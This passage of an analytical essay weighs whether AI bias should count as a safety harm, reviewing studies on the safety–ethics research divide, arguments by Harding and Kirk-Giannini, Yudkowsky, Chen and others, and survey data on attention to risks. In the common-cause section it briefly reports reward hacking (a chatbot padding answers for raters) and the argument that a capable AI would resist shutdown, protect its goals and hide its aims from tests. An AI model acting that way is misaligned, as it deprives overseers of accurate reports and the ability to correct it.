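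To avoid this problem, Silva and Oduro offer three measures that they say do not depend on how they classified the papers. One is the count of eight, but it is not really independent, because a paper about racial bias would probably have been classified as ethics before anyone counted. The wording of the abstracts is better evidence. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the racial harm in terms of safety. This was true even when safety measures caused the harm, for example when filters for toxic language penalised speakers of African American English. The third measure is where the papers appeared. Three ethics conferences published 55% of the papers on race but only 2.5% of all the papers in the study. On this evidence, people who study racial harm seldom call it a safety problem, and they mostly publish in different places from people who study safety. An abstract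 may leave out something the paper discusses, so the exact counts matter less than the size of the gap.

Silva and Oduro conclude that the field's idea of humanity leaves Black people out. The counts are consistent with that, but also with a division of labour in which researchers send work on race to the conferences with the most expertise in it. Neither explanation easily accounts for the finding that only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about interpreting models' internal workings, attacking models to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Some of these methods could also help with bias. Karvonen and Marks, for example, used a model's internal activity to reduce racial gaps in hiring decisions.

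Safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences. They used a list of keywords for each field to classify the papers and then the authors, and built a network linking people who had written a paper together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of links joined people in the same field, compared with about half if authors had chosen co-authors without regard to field. Of the pairs with one author from each field, 16.9% were connected by five or fewer links, compared with 21.5% when the researchers assigned the field labels at random.

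The separation is real, but the 83% figure may overstate it. About half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields. The published percentages are consistent with counting only two groups, so it is unclear how the study treated these mixed authors. Chemists also write mostly with other chemists, and the study doesn't compare this separation with the separation between other neighbouring fields. Roytburg and Miller stress that a few authors hold the fields together, because 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes from one field to the other. With randomly assigned field labels, the figure was 86.4%, so this concentration mostly reflects how scientists collaborate in general.

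Roytburg and Miller believe the split has spread into policy, and cite the 2025 international report as an example, saying it largely neglected bias. That is too harsh, since the 2025 edition has a section on bias, but it would be a fairer description of the next edition.

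## Arguments for and against counting bias as a safety harm

Engineers, catastrophe researchers and governments all use the word "safety" differently, so current usage doesn't settle whether it includes bias. A better answer requires an argument that one definition would work better than the others.

### A concept that unifies the field and reduces harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, ask which concept of AI safety would serve its purposes best, whatever people now mean by the term. Their argument for the broad sense has three premises:

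1. A good concept of AI safety explains what makes the field's central research projects a single field.
2. A good concept also helps to reduce the harm that AI causes.
3. The broad sense, which covers all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, does both jobs better than any narrower or wider one.

Work on bias would then be part of AI safety.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect a definition to reduce harm (premise 2) because, although no definition hurts anyone directly, they think definitions influence which projects get money and which experts governments consult. They also hold that a field needs a unifying idea (premise 1). One could object that many university departments manage without one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a shared aim of reducing harm explains why philosophical work on whether machines would seek power belongs with technical work on detecting strange inputs, a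 connection that is otherwise far from obvious.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the catastrophic sense excludes much of what researchers already call AI safety, such as work on interpreting models or making them harder to fool. Researchers do that work on present models, and it applies to small harms as well as large ones. They also say that the engineering sense excludes the philosophical work on power-seeking, which uses no engineering methods. But they define that sense by its methods, so this objection doesn't apply to Guide 51, which defines safety by the kinds of harm it covers.

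A critic could reply that reducing harm is too broad an aim to define a field. Seat belts and vaccines both reduce harm, but they belong to different fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's best answer is that harms from AI often share a source. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. This is convincing for language models, but less so for the bank's loan formula, whose harms have little in common with either of these.

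The argument that the broad sense of "safety" reduces harm rests on a comparison of three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent, the second considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. The first should do best, because it can choose any project open to the other two. However, the comparison assumes that a community with a broad definition would also rank its projects well. A narrow focus also does no damage if somebody else does the remaining work, just as a heart clinic does no harm by turning away patients with broken legs if there is a fracture clinic next door.

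One argument against leaving bias to a group outside AI safety is that often no such group exists, or the two groups don't talk to each other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want researchers on both kinds of harm to share conferences, and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. These proposals are sensible, but a company could adopt them without calling work on bias "safety".

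Their definition also leaves out some objections to discrimination. They concede that questions of power, legitimacy, and justice for people harmed by AI are not naturally questions about reducing harm. The applicant lost points for her foreign surname, but the bank would have refused her anyway, so their definition covers her complaint only if unequal treatment is itself a harm.

### A common cause

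Another argument for inclusion is that bias and misalignment are the same fault:

1. A biased model treats some people badly because its developers trained it on what they could measure in place of what they meant.
2. A misaligned model, one that pursues something its developers did not intend, goes wrong for the same reason.
3. Problems with the same cause have the same remedies, so one field should study them.

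*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls fairness and bias "fundamentally alignment problems". It compares a developer to someone drafting a contract, who can't write down everything the parties want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) puts the idea in symbols. Let r\*(x, y) be the true value of output y in situation x, and r̃(x, y) the reward that developers can measure. The proxy gap is

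Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

and the reward is misspecified when it ranks outputs in a different order from the true value. The care-management model fits this well. Suppose one patient has five chronic conditions and will cost $6,000 next year, while another has three and will cost $7,000. A model that predicts cost ranks the healthier patient first, and a more accurate forecast only makes that mistake more reliable. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) counts the training data as part of the proxy, along with the loss function, so data with too few members of a group would fit the account too.

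Bias can also be deliberate. Suppose a bank's managers want to keep out group B and build a model that does so. The model does what they intended, so it is aligned with the bank but badly biased. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) can accommodate this case because it divides misalignment into problems with objectives, with information and with principals, the people whose goals a system is meant to serve. It gives predictive policing as an example of a problem with objectives. The bank's problem is with its principals, and better measurement would not solve it. The bank's model can still be called misaligned, but then bias and misalignment do not have a single cause.

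After training, the care-management model only forecasts costs and can't raise them, whereas a model that acts can look for outputs that score well but are bad. For example, a chatbot may pad its answers because raters prefer long ones. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a system that keeps optimising a fixed and incomplete proxy will eventually leave its designer worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. Roughly, the system keeps giving up what the proxy omits to get more of what the proxy measures. *Alignment via Generalization* adds that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps.

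Scheming and loss of control make the difference larger. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the standard argument that a sufficiently intelligent AI with almost any goal would have reason to stay switched on, acquire resources and protect its goal from change. It might also hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them. If so, its developers could not trust its test results, and might be unable to withdraw it once they discovered the fault. The bank's formula, by contrast, can't recognise an audit, and a manager can switch it off at any time. The contrast is weaker for chatbots, because those in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring audit usually recognised one kind of fairness test.

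Only some of the remedies apply in both fields. Choosing a better target greatly reduced the care-management model's bias, and developers of language models revise their reward models for much the same reason. Methods for interpreting models are also useful in both, as Karvonen and Marks's work on hiring showed. But equalising error rates between groups would not stop a model from deceiving its developers, and testing whether a model can help build a weapon does not show whether its lending decisions are biased. The common cause is a good reason for the two fields to share methods of choosing and checking objectives, but a weak reason to merge them.

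### When bias injures people

The shortest argument for inclusion starts from physical harm:

1. Some biased systems injure people or delay treatment they need.
2. Preventing injury is a matter of safety.
3. Whatever causes injury is therefore a matter of safety too.

The evidence for premise 1 is uneven. Investigators have not traced a road injury to a detector's bias, but pulse oximeters delayed treatment for Black and Hispanic patients. Nobody seriously disputes premise 2 for ordinary engineering, but a single injury is far too small to count as a safety harm in the catastrophic sense.

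Premise 3 is too broad. Rust is a safety problem on a bridge because the bridge may collapse, but that doesn't make it one on a garden gate. Likewise, the oximeter's fault already counts as a safety harm because it delays treatment, and bias is only the cause. The oximeter case therefore doesn't show that bias in a hiring model is a safety harm when the model injures nobody.

A defender of the argument can reply that engineers look for known causes of injury before anyone is hurt, and that they will miss bias unless they compare groups. This is a strong case for testing medical devices and vehicles on each group separately. It supports treating bias as a safety hazard when it could cause injury, but it does not extend to lost jobs or insults.

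### Different problems, different names

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, objects to a single label. In an interview with Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, he said people need different names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and for having banks' AIs make fair loans. His argument is roughly this:

1. It is usually wiser to think about different problems separately.
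2. Extinction and unfair loans are different problems.
3. A shared name encourages people to think about them together.

The common-cause argument only partly succeeds as an objection to premise 2. Premise 3 is more open to objection. The word "medicine" covers the treatment of both acne and brain tumours without leading surgeons to confuse the two. Yudkowsky could reply that a name affects institutions more than it affects how people think, because a government that founds an "AI safety institute" must decide what its staff will work on.

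Premise 1 may support a broader conclusion than Yudkowsky wants. A terrorist using a chatbot to make a weapon is a different problem from an AI that escapes human control, so these would also need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which also works on extinction risk, told Albergotti that people should just be precise, and talk about deepfakes if they mean deepfakes. If everyone did this, "AI safety" would fall out of use instead of being reserved for extinction risk.

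*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that reserving the word "safety" for other harms implies that biased policing, for example, is not a safety matter for the people it affects. Someone jailed because of a false match would have reason to disagree.

Each side also accuses the other of redefining safety. Yudkowsky guesses that some bias researchers want to broaden every term for work on preventing human extinction in order to kill that work. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on an AI Bill of Rights, replies that safety work always covered a broad range of harms and that the British institute tried to narrow it. Even if one of them is right, that doesn't settle which definition is better, because a good definition can be proposed for bad reasons.

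### The severity of extinction

A related argument is about how bad the harms are:

1. Human extinction would be far worse than discrimination, and nobody could put it right afterwards.
2. There is a real chance that AI will cause it.
3. A field should confine itself to the gravest risks it faces.

People often cite Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped found modern machine learning, for this view. In a remark that Häggström quotes, Hinton calls the replacement of humans by smarter machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". But he says in the same sentence that people need to confront bias urgently, so his remark supports premise 1 but not premise 3.

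Few people deny premise 1, but Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, object to how some people calculate with it. Suppose a project would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, it would save 8,000 lives on average. Also counting a trillion people who might live later raises the figure to about a million. Loi and colleagues argue that a large enough imagined future outweighs any violation of people's rights today, and that the probability used in the calculation is only an opinion. They add that a society that tolerates such violations may weaken its democracy and so become less able to deal with an existential threat.

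The figure of 8,000 lives doesn't depend on future people, so part of this criticism doesn't apply to the case for taking extinction seriously. That case still depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody has measured. *Big bang, low bar* answers a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. The paper argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. No definition of safety will resolve the disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is, which, according to Bristow and colleagues, underlies many of the other disputes between the two camps.

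Premise 3 is the weak point. A hospital treats heart attacks before broken wrists without denying that a broken wrist is a medical problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the same point about research. If work on catastrophes prevents more harm than other work, a field that defines safety broadly will still give it priority. They suspect that it doesn't prevent more, but they offer little argument for this. The severity of extinction may well justify spending more on preventing it, and a small agency could reasonably work on nothing else, but neither decision requires denying that discrimination is a safety harm.

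### An overloaded concept

1. If bias counts as a safety harm, so does almost every other bad effect of AI.
2. No agency or profession can deal with almost every bad effect of AI.
3. The meaning of "safety" should match what some agency or profession can take responsibility for.

To support premise 2, Albergotti asks readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects American workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. He also reports that a participant in a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee worried that if safety includes content moderation and the diversity of AI images, conservatives may come to see all of it as "woke AI", even work to prevent bioweapons, which hardly anyone opposes.

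People who defend premise 1 often cite John Tasioulas's complaint that the 2023 summit's declaration stretched safety to cover almost all values. His full remark, in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), is more favorable to the broad sense, because he also hopes the wider meaning shows that the focus on existential risk was too restrictive. The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration* describes "safety" as a politically neutral banner that different factions could gather under, and says a major question is how to interpret and rank the values beneath it.

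The broad sense has some limits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude questions of legitimacy and work on making AI beneficial, such as new forms of political representation. But lost jobs and pollution are harms, so most of Albergotti's list would remain.

His comparison with OSHA supports narrow agencies better than it supports a narrow concept of safety. OSHA can leave discrimination to another agency, the EEOC, just as dentists leave eyes to other specialists even though health includes both teeth and eyes. This arrangement fails if the other agency stops doing its part, and the EEOC has now ruled out suing employers over disparate impact. Listing bias separately from safety also did not protect NIST's framework from the political risk.

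Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* defends a loose concept of AI safety, calling it a "boundary object" that lets different groups share a rough understanding without agreeing on a definition. That looseness is useful at a summit but not when somebody has to certify a product. The article itself notes that a model could be safe under SB 1047, a California bill about catastrophic harm, and still fail the standard in the White House's AI Bill of Rights.

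### Trade-offs that a single word can hide

1. Changes that make a system fairer sometimes make it more dangerous, and the reverse.
2. If both properties count as "safety", a developer can report progress on one and hide a loss on the other.
3. Developers should therefore keep the two apart.

Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of requests for help with weapons and scores 60 out of 100 on a fairness test. Its successor refuses 85% and scores 80. A "safety score" that averaged the two numbers would rise from 77.5 to 82.5, although three times as many dangerous requests would get through. Fairness and safety do sometimes conflict (premise 1). For example, filters for toxic language have penalised speakers of African American English, though one might doubt that such conflicts are common.

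Fearnley and Habli raise this worry and cite *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of the related problem of presenting a gain in a model's general ability as progress on safety. To see which tests allow this, Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models an ability score, based on the main pattern in its results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then correlated these scores with the models' results on tests used to measure safety. A high correlation means a developer could improve the result just by building a bigger model.

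| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers match what people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It prefers fewer stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It doesn't guess from stereotypes when the facts are missing | −37.3% |
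| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half the safety tests mostly measured general ability, but these three bias tests did not. Ren and colleagues want to define safety research as work on goals that can be measured separately from general ability. By that standard, bias has a better claim to inclusion than "alignment" as MT-Bench measures it, so the study gives little support for leaving bias out. Some bias scores do track ability, such as those on BBQ's easier questions, where the text supplies the answer. These scores had a 76.8% correlation with ability, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety measure. The study's models date from 2024 or earlier, and a low correlation with ability doesn't show that a test is good.

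The worry about hidden trade-offs remains, but it should be directed at the averaging. Engineers already write safety cases, documents that argue from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Fearnley and Habli suggest that, under a wider concept of safety, these documents could also state for whom developers reduced each harm and who decided on the trade-offs. A developer who did that could call both properties "safety" without hiding the trade-offs.

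### Justice turned into administration

People who care most about discrimination sometimes oppose the safety label too. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, argues along these lines:

1. Discrimination by AI is partly a question of who has power over whom.
2. Safety policy deals with problems through audits, standards and reports.
3. Audits, standards and reports leave power where it is.

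On this view, treating discrimination as a safety problem leaves an important part of it untouched. Chen supports this with a history by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s the Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and spoke of a right to safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this language made lawful violence by the state more acceptable. Reformers focused on modernising police procedures, and prisons kept growing.

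A lost job is a harm whoever holds the power, but this is compatible with premise 1, because Chen claims only that power is part of the problem. Premise 2 describes most safety policy fairly, though regulators can also ban a dangerous product. Premise 3 is too strong, because the laboratory test of Britain's police face-recognition program was an audit, and it gave critics numbers that the police had to answer.

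Chen's best reply is that an audit checks only what it was designed to check. Suppose the Dutch tax administration had used a model with identical error rates for citizens and foreigners. The model would have passed a bias audit, but officials could still have demanded that parents repay years of childcare benefit over a missing signature. Families would have lost their savings at the same rate in every group. The auditors would not have been responsible for asking whether the repayment rule was just, or whether the state should score parents at all.

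Chen accepts that AI should be safe and credits the people working to reduce bias, but objects to labeling all of this work "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own concession about justice and power supports at least that objection.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Many bias researchers resist the safety label because they think fear of extinction takes attention and money away from their work. Häggström, who says his own sympathies lie mostly with the catastrophe side, finds that demands for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from researchers on present harms. He imagines the public giving AI's risks 100 units of attention, 30 to catastrophe and 70 to present harms. If the total is fixed and attention to catastrophe rises to 50, attention to present harms falls to 50. But if alarm about catastrophe raises the total to 130, attention to present harms could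 rise to 80.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated how far AI could cause various harms, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows how the items about existential risk changed people's ratings of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

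| Rating of immediate harms | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The significance tests correct for the number of hypotheses tested. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in May is what critics of extinction talk would expect, but it just missed the usual cut-off for significance. The larger June study did not replicate it. Its results imply a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as May's looks unlikely. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

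This is good evidence about people's opinions just after they read a few headlines, but it can't show what happens to budgets, laws or researchers' careers. It also doesn't test the most obvious way crowding out could happen, in which an editor with space for five stories about AI runs five about extinction and none about biased loans. The title of the commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes a much more general claim than the experiments support.

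Other evidence covers some of these gaps. Häggström cites a 2023 experiment by Friedrich, in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on problems such as bias. He also cites Grunewald's analysis of the period after warnings about extinction filled the news in spring 2023. Grunewald looked at new policies, web searches, the online followings of AI ethics researchers, and grants, and found that attention and money for present harms mostly rose. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million, more than twice its previous largest grant to the group. These trends make it very unlikely that support collapsed, at least that year. But ChatGPT was drawing attention to AI in general at the time, and support for work on present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

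Loi and colleagues point to the $336 million that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, has directed to safety research focused on alignment. That is a large imbalance, but it shows that alignment research draws money away from work on present harms only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to that work. A donor who fears extinction might have spent it on pandemics instead. The British government's decision to drop bias from its AI institute's work in 2025 is better evidence that priorities compete within an organisation with limited staff. However, ministers replaced it mainly with security and crime, so fear of extinction doesn't fully explain the decision.

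People who fear an AI catastrophe may have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long. Concern rises more when people hear about immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

### Assessing bias beside physical safety

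A middle position keeps bias and physical safety as separate categories but assesses them in one process, much as NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways the safety and ethics camps can deal with each other: confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and "critical bridging", which concentrates on problems both camps share. They favour bridging. The middle position keeps the separate compartments but requires the people in them to examine the same system together.

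A hospital buying a model to prioritise patients would first list who the model affects and how it could harm them. It would then check the risk of injury against a tolerable limit, and the differences between groups against a stated standard of fairness. A single committee would see both sets of results before and after the model went into use, and would record any trade-off and who had approved it.

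A shared process meets several of the objections. Bias and safety keep their own names and experts, and nobody averages their scores. Fearnley and Habli think that keeping some distinction between fields helps to show who is responsible for what and which methods to use. People who would never call bias a safety harm would still consider it. A shared process also makes it less likely that a regulator will learn of a disparity long after the police did, as happened with face recognition in Britain.

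It leaves open what the committee should do when the categories conflict. Suppose 10,000 seriously ill patients arrive over a few years, and the hospital can choose between two models.

| | Group A (8,000 patients) | Group B (2,000 patients) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by model X | 80 (1%) | 60 (3%) | 140 |
| Missed by model Y | 128 (1.6%) | 32 (1.6%) | 160 |

Model X misses fewer people overall, but model Y treats the groups equally. Choosing Y would mean 28 fewer missed patients in group B and 48 more in group A. The hospital would choose X under a rule that physical safety always comes first. It would choose Y under a rule that no group may face a risk above 2%, which an engineer could defend without mentioning fairness. The process makes the choice visible, but the hospital still needs a reason to prefer one rule to the other.

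The choice is harder when the harms are of different kinds. A bus company's reaction test might prevent crashes but also reject more older applicants, and injuries avoided and jobs lost have no common unit. Disparate-impact law offers a partial answer, since a company has to give up a job-related test only for one that works equally well. The law would therefore let the company keep its test even if another excluded far fewer people but let through a slightly larger number of dangerous drivers. Whether the company ought to switch anyway depends on how many injuries a fairer chance of a job is worth, and who should decide that.
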